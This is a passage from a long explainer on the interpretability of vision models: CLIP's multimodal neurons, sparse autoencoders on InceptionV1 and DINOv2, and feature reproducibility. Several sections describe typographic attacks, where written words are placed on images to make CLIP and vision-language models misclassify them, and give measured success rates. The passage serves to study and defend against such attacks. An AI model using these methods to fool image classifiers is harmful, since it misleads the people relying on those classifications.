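Besides dataset examples and feature visualization, they drew thousands of English words as images and recorded which ones activated each neuron most. Ordinary feature visualization works badly on a neuron like this, because it tends to jumble the different kinds of image together or to show only one of them. The researchers therefore steered it towards a theme by maximizing

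f(g(x)) + wᵀ( g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)) )

Here g(x) is the vector of activations in an early layer, and f computes the neuron's activation from it. The gradient ∇f lists how strongly the neuron's activation would rise with each early activation, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The weights w come from a small classifier trained to separate images on one theme, such as faces, from ordinary photographs. The second term rewards early activations that are typical of the theme and also raise the neuron's activation. With faces as the theme, the pictures for emotion neurons show smiles, tears or wide-eyed shock. These expressions are better evidence of what the neurons respond to than the faces themselves, because the researchers steered the pictures toward faces but not toward any particular expression.

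They sorted the neurons they found into families. The table gives a few.

| Family | Example | Images that activate it |
|---|---|---|
| People | Jesus Christ | crosses, crowns of thorns, paintings of him, his written name |
| Regions | Northern Hemisphere | bears, moose, coniferous forest, the top third of a world map |
| Emotions | surprise | surprised faces, even mostly hidden ones, and "OMG!" |
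| Colours | yellow | yellow things and the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon" |
| Counting | a repeated subject | several copies of the same person or thing |
| Art styles | several neurons | images drawn, rendered or photographed in a certain way |
| Digital alteration | neuron 1640 | images that show signs of digital editing |
| Spelling | "-ing" | strings of letters close to "-ing", in various sizes and rotations |

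The researchers estimate that about 4 percent of the neurons in this layer respond mainly to content associated with a region of the world, or 8 percent under a looser definition. Many of these region neurons respond to the corresponding part of a world map even when the map has no labels.

English has many more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion neurons, and the neurons appear to work in combination. If x_img is the vector of image neurons and x_text is the text encoder's output, CLIP's score for the pair is roughly

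x_imgᵀ W x_text / ( ‖x_img‖ ‖x_text‖ )

for some table of weights W. Putting a sentence such as "I feel jealous" into x_text turns W x_text into one weight for each image neuron. Goh and colleagues looked for the few neurons that best distinguished each emotion word from the others. Jealousy came out as success plus grumpiness, boredom as relaxation plus grumpiness, and surprise as celebration plus shock. The formula ignores where things are in the image, so they checked it by raising the top neuron's activation on a blank picture. The score for the emotion word rose, as predicted. But they also removed neurons for letter pairs by hand before publishing these sums, so the network's own versions are messier.

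### How well the names fit

The table's examples were selected from thousands of neurons, and such a selection could make any network look interpretable. Goh and colleagues therefore also judged a sample of 50 neurons. They classified 76 percent as interpretable, 18 percent as polysemantic with recognizable parts, and 6 percent as not yet interpretable. Because the sample was so small, the true share of interpretable neurons could plausibly be anywhere from 64 to 88 percent. The test was also lenient, because people only had to find a common theme in what activates a neuron, which is easier than predicting how strongly a new image will activate it.

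Some of the polysemantic neurons respond to oddly linked subjects. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. The researchers suggest that such concepts might overlap in one superficial respect, in this case spelling, and then spread from there, though they have not ruled out coincidence.

The researchers studied the Donald Trump neuron much more closely. They divided its range of activations into equal steps, collected images from every step, and sorted about 650 of them by hand without seeing the activations. Above 30 standard deviations, more than 90 percent of the images were related to Trump. (Values that high would essentially never occur on a bell curve, but these activations have much thicker tails.) Images of associates such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon activated the neuron more weakly. This measures what share of the strongly activating images are about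 Trump, but not how many images of Trump the neuron misses. To check for misses, the researchers also searched the web for photographs of Trump and other public figures speaking at a microphone and compared the neuron's responses.

Rainbow flags, Martin Luther King Jr. and the video game Fortnite were at the other end of the range. The sample contained only four images about black or gay rights, so the researchers collected the top ten search results for each subject. These reliably pushed the neuron to roughly three to six standard deviations below zero. The network replaces negative values with zero before passing them on, so this neuron sends later parts of CLIP the same signal for a rainbow flag as for anything else that leaves it inactive. But CLIP still has the weights that produce the negative values, and probably no one would have thought to test for them.

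A third neuron shows that naming a neuron by its strongest examples alone can mislead. The word "Ghana" activates it more than any other word, and its strongest activations come from flags, country names and similar signs of African nations. But in more than 400 labelled images, its medium activations were mostly related to people's ethnicity. Medium activations are far more common than strong ones, so the name "Africa neuron", though fair for the extreme cases, misrepresents the neuron's usual behaviour.

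### Classifying a dog as a piggy bank

If a neuron responds to both a thing and its written name, someone could activate it by writing the name on something else. OpenAI's announcement of the research gives the example of neuron 1330, the finance neuron, which responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Writing dollar signs over a photograph of a dog raises the neuron's activation and therefore the score for "piggy bank", so CLIP classifies the dog as a piggy bank. OpenAI calls this a typographic attack.

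A few neurons can shift a classification this far because each category depends heavily on only a few. Goh and colleagues built a simple ImageNet classifier that used only about three of CLIP's image neurons per category, and the correct category was still among its top five predictions for 56.4 percent of images.

"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" measured how often typographic attacks on CLIP work by adding the same text at eight fixed positions on ImageNet photographs. An attack succeeded when the intended wrong category became CLIP's top answer. The test used 1,000 images for each attack, leaving out any that CLIP had already put in that category.

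| Text | Intended category | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The best attack had a 97 percent success rate. In one example, CLIP gave an image of a meerkat with "iPod" written across it a 95.5 percent probability of being an iPod and a 0.2 percent probability of being a meerkat.

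The researchers found "trash", "meow" and "$$$" by looking for neurons that seemed sensitive to certain text, so these three attacks test the descriptions of those neurons. Each description correctly predicted a mistake that no ordinary set of test photographs would have revealed. The test is imperfect because text on a photograph changes many neurons at once, and another neuron may have contributed to the mistake. People can also make such attacks without studying neurons. The researchers found "shark" and "iPod" by trying the names of ImageNet categories, and OpenAI reports that a handwritten label is often enough.

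### Later models

Much larger tests now exist. For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed objects next to sticky notes with an unrelated word written on them, such as a clock with a note that reads "taxi". The 1,162 photographs cover 660 kinds of object and 206 words or phrases. The team also made a copy of each photograph with the note blanked out, and asked each model to choose between the object and the written word.

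Across 99 models of CLIP's general type, a handwritten word lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. One of OpenAI's own CLIP models fell from 99.2 to 33.9 percent. Guessing between the object and the written word would have given 50 percent, but this model chose the word about twice as often as the object. A single design trained on ten different collections of images and captions scored from 68 to 92 percent, depending on the collection.

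Vision-language models combine an image encoder with a large language model so that people can ask questions about a picture. In the same test, GPT-4o fell only from 99.5 to 96.8 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 from 99.3 to 91.1 percent. Results from the LLaVA family, an open series of such models, hint at the reason. All the versions that Westerhoff and colleagues tested use the weak CLIP encoder just described, but two with smaller language models scored about 58 percent, while the one with the largest scored 85 percent. A larger language model can apparently make up for some of the encoder's mistakes. But when the researchers gave a LLaVA model a more robust encoder and changed nothing else, they saw no clear improvement, so the encoder can't be the whole problem.

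A handwritten note with an unrelated word is a mild attack, however. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) tested four vision-language models on this attack and two harder ones. In one of the harder attacks, software planned the text and its position to suit the scene. In the other, a vision-language model wrote misleading text specific to each image. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

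| Model | Handwritten note | Text planned to suit the scene | Text written by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.7 | 71.9 | 17.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 92.9 | 72.3 | 11.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.7 | 59.3 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1 | 86.8 | 54.8 |

Lu and colleagues also tested which properties of the text cause the errors. They edited only the writing in 600 attacked images. Two of the models answered correctly 57 percent of the time with the original text. Blurring it, rotating it or changing its font raised accuracy to 65 percent. Scrambling it, deleting it or replacing it with a neutral word raised accuracy to 87 percent, close to the 89 percent on images without any added text. The meaning of the words caused most of the errors, as one would expect if these models contain something like CLIP's neurons, although the experiment didn't look inside them.

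People have difficulty naming the colour of a word's ink when the word spells a different colour, which is known as the Stroop effect. CLIP also makes many errors on this task, according to Goh and colleagues. More recent models have similar trouble with fonts. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) reports a test in which models pick the font of some text from 15 options. When the text spelled out the name of a different font, accuracy fell from 56.7 to 29.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, from 34.0 to 15.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 26.7 to 16.9 percent for GPT-5.2. All three were poor at recognizing fonts to begin with, so this is a narrower weakness than mistaking a clock for a taxi. The tests don't cover the stronger models released since.

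### Where the written word enters

The original study dealt with convolutional networks, but most later versions of CLIP are transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and keeps a vector for each one, plus an extra vector, the class token, that ends up summarizing the whole image. Units called attention heads move information between these vectors. To update the class token, a head extracts a vector vⱼ from each patch j, gives it a weight aⱼ, and adds the weighted sum Σ aⱼvⱼ to the token.

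In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for where information about written words enters the class token, CLIP's summary of the image. At every layer of several CLIP transformers, they trained one simple classifier to identify the object from the class token and another to identify the word written on the image. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word was scarce at first and rose sharply in the second half of the network. By the last layer, the classifier could identify the word more than 99 percent of the time.

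They then put text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention to the patches went to that area. In the smallest model, a few heads stood out, all in the second half of the layers and just before the sharp rise. Switching off heads of this kind, at most about a tenth of the total, raised accuracy on attacked ImageNet images by up to 22 percentage points and lowered it on ordinary ones by less than one point. They could also strengthen or weaken the effect by changing how much these heads attended to the class token instead of the patches. The attack worked less often when more attention went to the class token.

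A head can attend to text without passing on anything about what it means. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, therefore scored both things together. They took random directions in the space of a head's output. For each direction, let Vⱼ be the amount of it in patch j, and F = Σ aⱼVⱼ the amount that reaches the class token. Attending slightly more to patch j then changes F in proportion to

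aⱼ (Vⱼ − F)

Suppose a patch with text has a weight of 0.6 and a value of 2, and two other patches have weights of 0.3 and 0.1 and values of 0. F is then 1.2, and the three results are 0.48, −0.36 and −0.12, so only the patch with text supports this direction. A head that gives such results for many directions and images probably carries information about written text. When the researchers cut these heads off from the image patches in one large CLIP model, its accuracy on a set of labelled objects rose from 53.4 to 76.2 percent. The share of images it classified by the written word fell from 42.0 to 14.4 percent.

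The same team tried a similar fix on the image encoders of seven vision-language models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 families. Average gains ranged from 0.01 to 1.7 points per model. This might mean that text in an image reaches the language model by many routes, or that the fix works poorly on these systems because it was designed around the class token, which many of them lack. Researchers have a good account of the components behind typographic attacks in CLIP, but not in the systems that people now use.

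In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) used dictionary learning to split each head's output into separate features. Some features responded to images that look alike, such as pictures of Siamese cats. Others responded to images that had only similar writing in common, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor". Many heads contained almost only one of these two kinds of feature. If this is right, these transformers process appearance and writing partly separately, and combine them when the heads add their results to the same summary. The work on heads doesn't establish whether CLIP's transformers also have single neurons like the one for Spider-Man.

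Neurons that link pictures to words can form without any training on images. In 2023, Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues connected GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, to an image encoder trained without language. They trained only a linear layer between the two. Inside GPT-J they found neurons that responded to a particular subject in the image and made the corresponding word more likely in the caption. Since GPT-J's weights had not changed, these neurons must have formed during its training on text.

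### Foreseeable in kind

In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported on single neurons in people with epilepsy, whose doctors had placed electrodes deep in their brains. One neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, including some in costume, to sketches of her and to her written name. The Spider-Man neuron found in CLIP sixteen years later is similar, but less so than it first appears. Quiroga connected the human cells with memory, and Goh and colleagues warn that calling CLIP's neurons "concept neurons" invites people to read too much into them. Goh and colleagues consider CLIP's neurons closer to topics, since the Trump neuron also responds to Mike Pence and a neuron for morning responds to pictures of breakfast.

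"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" argues that CLIP's multimodal neurons seem natural in retrospect. Language models were already known to group words by topic, so the text encoder was likely to do the same. For the two encoders to agree, either the text encoder had to stop grouping words by topic or the image encoder had to develop visual equivalents. The argument is convincing about what kind of feature to expect, and someone could have made it before CLIP existed, but it doesn't predict which specific features will appear. Every CLIP model the researchers examined has a neuron for Australia, but some have none for the United Kingdom.

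Most of these neurons therefore respond to subjects that people can readily name, such as Spider-Man, although nobody gave CLIP a list of them. The associations within a neuron were harder to foresee than its subject. OpenAI reports that neuron 1257 fires both for dark-skinned people and for gorillas. Nobody chose that association, and an engineer writing features by hand would never have included it. It could have been imagined, though, because Google's photo software had labelled two Black people as gorillas in 2015, and OpenAI itself compares the neuron to earlier incidents of this kind. In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't say how strongly the neuron responds to each group of images or how much it affects CLIP's classifications.

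Goh and colleagues also measured how closely CLIP associates "Terrorist" with "Muslims". They ran pictures of single words through the image encoder and subtracted the average output for 10,000 English words to remove what all pictures of text have in common. The results for the two words had a similarity of 0.52, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. No other word scored higher with "Terrorist" except those containing "terror". People already know to check for religious and racial bias, and the researchers worry more about prejudices that nobody is looking for. After finding a neuron that responds to children, toys, children's drawings and words such as "mom", they suggested that CLIP might treat parents differently when a child's drawing hangs in the background, though they had no evidence that it does.

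### The missing San Francisco neuron

A catalogue of neurons can also miss things that CLIP detects. Members of the OpenAI team ran their own photographs through CLIP and noticed that it could often tell when one came from San Francisco, and sometimes even from which neighbourhood, such as Twin Peaks. This observation is anecdotal, but CLIP's developers had separately shown that it can locate photographs to the level of a city. The team searched for a San Francisco neuron and didn't find one. The city also didn't seem to break down into neurons for simpler ideas like "California" and "city", as jealousy did into success and grumpiness. Most of the people CLIP can recognize have no neuron of their own either.

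OpenAI concluded that the information must be somewhere in the activations, perhaps as a direction across many neurons or in some more complicated form. If so, even carefully labelling every neuron individually would never reveal it.

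## What does dictionary learning find that single neurons do not show?

Dictionary learning can find features that nobody has thought to look for. It applies Olshausen and Field's sparse coding to the activations of a network layer instead of patches of photographs, and looks for a large set of directions such that each activation vector is a sum of a few of them. By contrast, someone who collects photographs of San Francisco and looks for a direction in CLIP that separates them from other photographs must already suspect that CLIP has a San Francisco direction.

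### More features than neurons

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues described one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. We can't distinguish a cat from a car by its activation alone, yet InceptionV1 rarely confuses the two, so the distinction must depend on the activations of other neurons.

One explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Features that never interfere with one another need directions at right angles, and a layer of 100 neurons has only 100 of those. If the directions can overlap slightly, the layer can store many more features.

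To find out whether training produces this arrangement, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built very small networks whose features they chose themselves. Each network had to squeeze a list of feature values x into a smaller number of neurons h and then recover the list:

h = Wx

x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

The loss was the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on some features than on others. When most features were active most of the time, the network used its neurons for the most heavily weighted features and dropped the rest. As the researchers made the features rarer, the network began to store more features than it had neurons. A version without the max(0, ·) step never did this, however rare the features were.

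### Three features in two neurons

The smallest interesting case has three features and two neurons, whose activations may be negative. The three directions are vectors of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction and replacing negative results with zero.

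| Active features | Activation vector | Dot products with w₁, w₂, w₃ | After max(0, ·) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, the network recovers it exactly, because the interference is negative and max(0, ·) removes it. With two active, the network recovers both at half strength, so the reconstruction, 0.5w₁ + 0.5w₂ = (0.25, 0.43), has the right direction but half the right length. With three active, the features cancel out and the network recovers none of them.

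Using different weights for the reading step would not help. Suppose some set of weights read feature 1 correctly both alone and in every pair. Adding feature 2 or feature 3 would have to leave the reading unchanged, so the weights would give zero for w₂ and for w₃. But the three directions add up to zero, so the weights would also give zero for w₁ and could not detect feature 1 even when it is alone.

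The scheme therefore works only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. If each of three features appears independently in half of all images, only 43 percent of the images that contain any feature contain exactly one. That share rises to 99 percent if each feature appears in 1 percent of images, and the network can then store the third feature with almost no added error.

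The example also produces polysemantic neurons. The first neuron's activation changes with all three features and the second's with two, so either neuron studied alone would show an unexplained mixture. When the networks in Elhage and colleagues' experiments had to represent five features in two neurons, they arranged the feature directions in a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon have a dot product of 0.31, which max(0, ·) does not remove because it is positive, so these networks also learned a slightly negative b that cuts off small values.

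These results come from purpose-built networks and artificial data, and the researchers say it is very unclear how far the findings generalize to real networks.

### The sparse autoencoder

If a real network does use superposition, the task is to recover the directions from the activations alone. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that attempts this. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, write its two halves as

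z = σ( W_enc(e − b_pre) + b_enc )

ê = W_dec z + b_pre

The encoder, on the first line, turns an activation vector e into a longer vector z, the sparse code. Here σ is a non-linear function such as max(0, ·). The decoder, on the second line, multiplies each entry of z by the matching column of W_dec and adds the results. Each column is a direction, and together they form the dictionary. Each entry of z gives the amount of one feature in e.

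Training adjusts the weights to minimize

‖e − ê‖² + λ Σ zₖ

over millions or billions of activation vectors. This is the objective of sparse coding again. Many newer SAEs replace the second term, the sparsity penalty, with a hard limit: they keep only the largest few entries of z and set the rest to zero. Sparse coding solves a separate optimization problem for every input. An SAE's encoder does the job in one step, which makes very large dictionaries affordable, but it is then subject to the kind of error in the three-feature example.

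An SAE is useful only if it limits how many directions can be active at once. Without a limit, an SAE with twice as many directions as the layer has neurons could give each neuron one direction for its positive values and one for its negative values. The reconstruction would be perfect, but researchers would be looking at the same neurons again. An SAE limited to a few directions per vector can't do this, so it has to find combinations of neuron values that tend to occur together.

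The training objective doesn't require a direction to mean anything to a person. Chiaburu and colleagues compared the usual scores for vision SAEs, such as reconstruction quality and sparsity, with a measure of how well a short description predicts a feature's activations. The usual scores didn't correlate with that measure or with one another. So a dictionary can reconstruct activations well and still contain features that nobody can interpret.

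### The missing curve detectors

InceptionV1 is a good test of dictionary learning because researchers already understood some of its neurons very well. A curve detector is a neuron that responds to curves facing a particular way, such as an arch or the left side of a circle. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten of them in the layer mixed3b. Drawn curves activated them by up to 24 standard deviations above their average for photographs, while brightness, colour and texture made little difference. Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand for one of the neurons, without seeing its activations, and the strongest activations came reliably from curves. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), the team worked out from the weights how the neurons detect curves and rebuilt the mechanism as an artificial network.

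Each curve detector responds to a range of angles, and another usually responds where that range ends. But the ten neurons left gaps, including two large ones. *Curve Detectors* offered "double curve" neurons in the same layer as a partial explanation. These neurons respond to curves at two very different angles.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on the network's first five layers, with eight times as many directions as neurons for mixed3b. Gorton tested the features with the same kind of drawn curves. Some features closely matched the known neurons, and others responded to curves at angles where no curve neuron had responded. So the layer represented those curves, but only in combinations of neurons.

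Neuron 359, a double curve neuron, contributed mainly to three features. Two of them responded to one curve each, and the third still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) and trained two more SAEs with a heavier sparsity penalty. In those, the double curve feature became weaker and the two single curve features became stronger. This supports the suspicion, but it also means the features depend on a setting the researcher chooses.

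The SAEs separated other mixtures too. One neuron in mixed3b responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side, and the SAE split it into a general boundary detector and one for fur. Olah's team had been unable to categorize neuron 44 in an earlier layer. An SAE split it into features for gradual changes in brightness at various angles, colour contrasts and complex Gabor filters.

Gorton presents these as examples and doesn't claim to have surveyed the layers. The SAE for mixed3b was trained on only one of the layer's branches, the neurons with 5 × 5 filters. Later experiments on the whole layer showed that many features are spread over several branches, so the first dictionary had probably missed some. Anyone who noticed the gaps could have predicted a curve detector to fill each one. This makes the result more useful as a check on the method, since it found features that people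 had independent reasons to expect.

### 32,000 directions in DINOv2

DINOv2 is a harder case because it was trained without labels or captions to suggest what its features might be. It is a vision transformer, and the version discussed here produces 261 vectors, called tokens, for each image. Of these, 256 correspond to patches of the image, one is the class token, and four are registers, which correspond to no patch and let the network store information about the whole image.

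Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained an SAE on these tokens using 1.4 million ImageNet images. Each token is a vector of 768 numbers, one per neuron. The SAE learned 32,000 directions, about 42 for every neuron, and represented each token with eight of them. This reconstructed more than 88 percent of the variance in the activations, and the rest might contain further features.

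A space with 768 dimensions has much more room than one with two neurons. For reference, the researchers calculated an arrangement of 32,000 unit vectors in 768 dimensions that overlap as little as possible. The largest dot product between any two was about 0.066, compared with a magnitude of 0.5 for the triangle. Even if eight features were active at full strength and all interfered with a ninth in the same direction, they would shift its reading by only 0.53, and usually they would partly cancel. The directions in the actual dictionary overlap more. Some form clusters of similar directions, and some pairs are nearly opposite, such as those for white shirts and black shirts.

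SAEs often find different directions when researchers retrain them on the same data. To reduce this variation, Fel and colleagues required every direction to be a weighted average of 128,000 cluster centres that summarize real activations.

Individual neurons would not have shown the same things. *Into the Rabbit Hull* reports that the directions are spread over many neurons, and *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compares neurons directly with SAE features on DINOv2, scoring each on how well it captures a broad category that includes many narrower ones, as "dog" includes all the breeds. Of 491,520 SAE features, 479 scored above 0.99. At that rate, about 60 of the network's 61,440 original units would have done so, but none did. Only six of 491,520 random directions did. The comparison may be a little unfair because, as Elhage and colleagues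 point out, there is reason to expect meaningful neurons only where something in the design, such as max(0, ·), acts on each neuron separately. The vectors that a transformer passes from layer to layer don't have this property.

A dictionary of 32,000 entries is too long to read through, so Fel and colleagues asked which features matter for particular tasks. For each task they used a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes its scores as weighted sums of DINOv2's activations. Replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction turns the score for class j into a sum over features, and the importance of feature k is its average term in that sum:

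importance = (average of zₖ) × (dₖ · wⱼ)

where dₖ is the feature's direction and wⱼ holds the probe's weights for the class. Because everything is linear, this is exactly what the feature adds to the score on average, apart from the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Sorting objects into ImageNet categories drew on a wide range of the dictionary. Marking out the regions of an image (segmentation) and estimating distance each drew on a smaller and mostly different part.

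### Elsewhere features

For many ImageNet categories, some of the most important features responded to the object or its parts, as expected. Usually, another was active around the object but not on it. In a photograph of a rabbit on grass, this feature was active across the grass and inactive on the rabbit. It disappeared when the researchers removed the rabbit, so it was not just detecting grass. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" features and summarize their meaning as "not the object, but the object exists".

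The importance scores are evidence that classification uses Elsewhere features. For several categories, including rabbit, fox and cat, an Elsewhere feature was consistently among the three most important. The classifier's design helps explain this. It averages all the patch vectors (and adds the class token separately), so a feature's location in the image makes no difference. Suppose a rabbit covers 40 of the 256 patches. A feature for rabbit fur that adds 5 to the score on each of those patches contributes 5 × 40/256 = 0.78 to the average. An Elsewhere feature that adds only 1 on each of the other 216 patches contributes 1 × 216/256 = 0.84.

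A separate experiment tested what makes the features active. The researchers hid random parts of an image, ran it through DINOv2 and the SAE, and recorded the feature's activation, repeating this 8,000 times for each explanation. They then calculated, for each position i in the image,

Γᵢ = average activation over all masks that leave i visible

If hiding the rabbit's head tends to switch the feature off, positions on the head get high values. For Elsewhere features, the highest values were on the animal, even though the features were active everywhere except on the animal. Information about the rabbit must therefore have moved to the patches of grass, which a transformer's attention heads allow.

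These results show that an Elsewhere feature adds substantially to the probe's score for "rabbit" and that its contribution depends on the rabbit, but not that the probe needs the feature. A stronger test would be to delete the Elsewhere features from the activations and measure how many images the probe then gets wrong. A probe trained without them might do just as well using the fur and ears. The probe was also added to DINOv2, which never learned to sort images into categories itself.

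DINOv2 may not have learned a kind of negation, because the rabbit-shaped hole could come partly from the SAE's limit of eight features per patch. On the rabbit, the SAE might use all eight for details such as fur, ears and eyes and drop a weaker component meaning "there is a rabbit in this picture." It might keep that component on the grass, where there is less to describe. The information would then be present in DINOv2's representation of every patch.

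These features can mislead someone who checks a classifier by looking at where its features are active. A heat map for the rabbit category would highlight the grass and suggest that the classifier has the well-known fault of relying on the background, but the masking test indicates that it doesn't.

### Borders, depth and lighting

The 50 features most important for segmentation in DINOv2 were all active in a narrow band along outlines, such as those of an animal's ear, a tower or a sea urchin's spines, and their directions lay close together in the dictionary. These features were less surprising, because engineers had been designing boundary detectors for decades.

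For depth, Fel and colleagues took the 100 most important features and altered images in five ways to see which alterations changed each feature's activation. One alteration was a local blur that removes soft shadows, and another was a warp that distorts perspective. The features fell into three main groups:

| Family | Alterations that affect it most | What it responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | warping, and filtering out everything except fine detail | lines that converge in the distance |
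| Shadows | local blur | cast shadows and gradual shading |
| Changes in detail | local and overall blur | places where fine texture meets coarse |

Many features were sensitive to more than one kind of alteration, so the groups aren't sharply separated. Fel and colleagues note that the third group resembles InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors. Because the two networks differ in design and training, the resemblance suggests that this kind of feature doesn't depend on one particular design or training method. But the resemblance is weaker evidence than the study of detector 110, because sensitivity to blur doesn't establish how a feature works.

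Two other dictionaries provide evidence that depth is important in DINOv2. *Archetypal SAE* (2025), an earlier study with 16,000 directions, found a feature for the shadows of dogs and suggested that the network might use shadows to judge depth. It also found features for the undersides of objects as different as zebras and aeroplanes. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained one dictionary on several networks at once and looked for features that were active in only one of them. Those active only in DINOv2 included features for perspective, for ground that slopes uphill in the background and for the tilt of the camera. Those active only in SigLIP, which learned from captions as CLIP did, included features that responded both to a thing and to text about it. This difference fits how the networks were trained, since captions rarely mention details such as sloping ground.

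Hundreds of the 32,000 features were active only on registers, while just one was active only on the class token. Fel and colleagues looked at the images that activated the register-only features and saw motion blur, lighting styles, ripples of light through water, wide-angle distortion and artistic styles. These are properties of a whole photograph, so it makes sense to store them away from any particular patch. The descriptions are based on looking at images, though. A simple way to check one of them would be to add motion blur to a sharp photograph and measure the feature's response.

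Three features were active throughout the data rather than sparsely, and indicated whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image. Partly because of such exceptions, Fel and colleagues suspect that DINOv2's activations are better described as mixtures of reference points than as sums of independent directions.

### Which features were new?

DINOv2 was trained without a designed vocabulary, so a feature counts as unlisted only if it is missing from a list that people might use to check the model. A typical list would cover objects, object parts, materials, colours and scenes.

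| Feature | On a typical list? | Already had a name? | Matches a known visual cue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borders | no, but familiar from earlier vision systems | yes | yes |
| Perspective, shadows, changes in detail | no | yes | yes, all are known cues to depth |
| Motion blur, lighting, lens distortion | no | yes, from photography | yes |
| Shadows of dogs | no | only as a phrase | partly |
| Elsewhere | no | no | no |

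Nobody had listed most of these features beforehand, but they were easy to name once somebody had seen them. Only the Elsewhere features had no name until the researchers gave them one, with some help from the computer scientist David Bau. A person can still tell when an Elsewhere feature should be active, because both the rabbit and the grass are visible, and the other features in the table also depend only on information that people can see.

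The table covers features that stood out because they were important for a task or confined to one kind of token. The other features in the dictionary may be less clearly defined.

### Two features in the same place

Some features are hard to name because they are active on nearly the same patches of the same images as another feature. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) found such pairs in *From Activation to Intervention*, where they trained SAEs on two newer networks, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, using photographs that included many species of birds and models of cars. The strongest examples barely help to tell the two features apart, even though one might represent whether a pattern is present and the other how dense it is.

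Their solution is to change the feature and redraw the picture. For each patch where the feature is strongly active, they replace the activation vector h with

h′ = h + (γ − 1) zₖ dₖ

With γ = 1 the vector stays the same, with γ = 0 the feature's contribution disappears, and with γ = 2 it doubles. The researchers add only this change to the original vector, because using the SAE's full reconstruction would introduce the SAE's errors. A separately trained decoder then turns the edited vector back into an image. If the spots on a bird's breast become denser as γ rises, while their colour stays the same, the feature probably represents density.

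To test whether the redrawn pictures help, Gu and colleagues gave a language model evidence about a feature and asked which of two new images would activate it more. Guessing would be right half the time. They tested 1,000 features for each combination of network and image collection. Given examples of strongly and weakly activating images, the language model was right in 68 to 77 percent of cases. Adding the redrawn pictures helped only slightly, raising accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points in seven of the eight combinations and lowering it by 0.7 in the eighth. The decoder may also bias the pictures, since it has learned to produce plausible images and might turn an odd change in the activations into a familiar one.

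The same method connects features of the whole image to features of its patches. Starting from a feature c of the class token, Gu and colleagues use backpropagation to find how its activation would change with each patch vector, which gives a gradient gₚ for patch p. They then score every patch feature by

Σₚ | zₚₖ · (gₚ · dₖ) |

which is large if the feature is present in the image and also affects c. Changing the patches along a combination of the highest-scoring features altered c more consistently than following the raw gradient did, and it also produced more stable changes in the redrawn pictures. The patch features behind a single class-token feature were often active in different places and had different visual effects when the researchers changed them one at a time.

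## Are the dictionary's directions parts of the network or products of the method?

A direction without a ready name could represent a visual concept that people lack, or an arbitrary slice of a familiar one, such as "curves tilted between 40 and 55 degrees". Looking at the images that activate it most can't show which, because an SAE returns as many directions as the researcher chooses, whatever the data. A better test is to train a second SAE and check whether it learns the same direction.

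### Training the dictionary twice

An SAE's weights start at random values set by a number called the seed. If a direction is part of the network, an SAE with a different seed should find it again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on language models. They trained two SAEs with different seeds on the same layer of a small model, Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order. An algorithm then paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other so that the paired directions were as similar as possible overall. Similarity was measured by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles.

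Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights and decoder direction both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same feature in the other SAE. By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42 percent of their features. The figure was 30 percent for SAEs with 131,000 directions trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B. Among nine SAEs trained on the small model with different seeds, about 35 percent of an SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

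Many of the unshared features were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner, with an agreement of 0.10, responded to single characters inside longer words. So even if a feature is easy to describe, another run may not find it.

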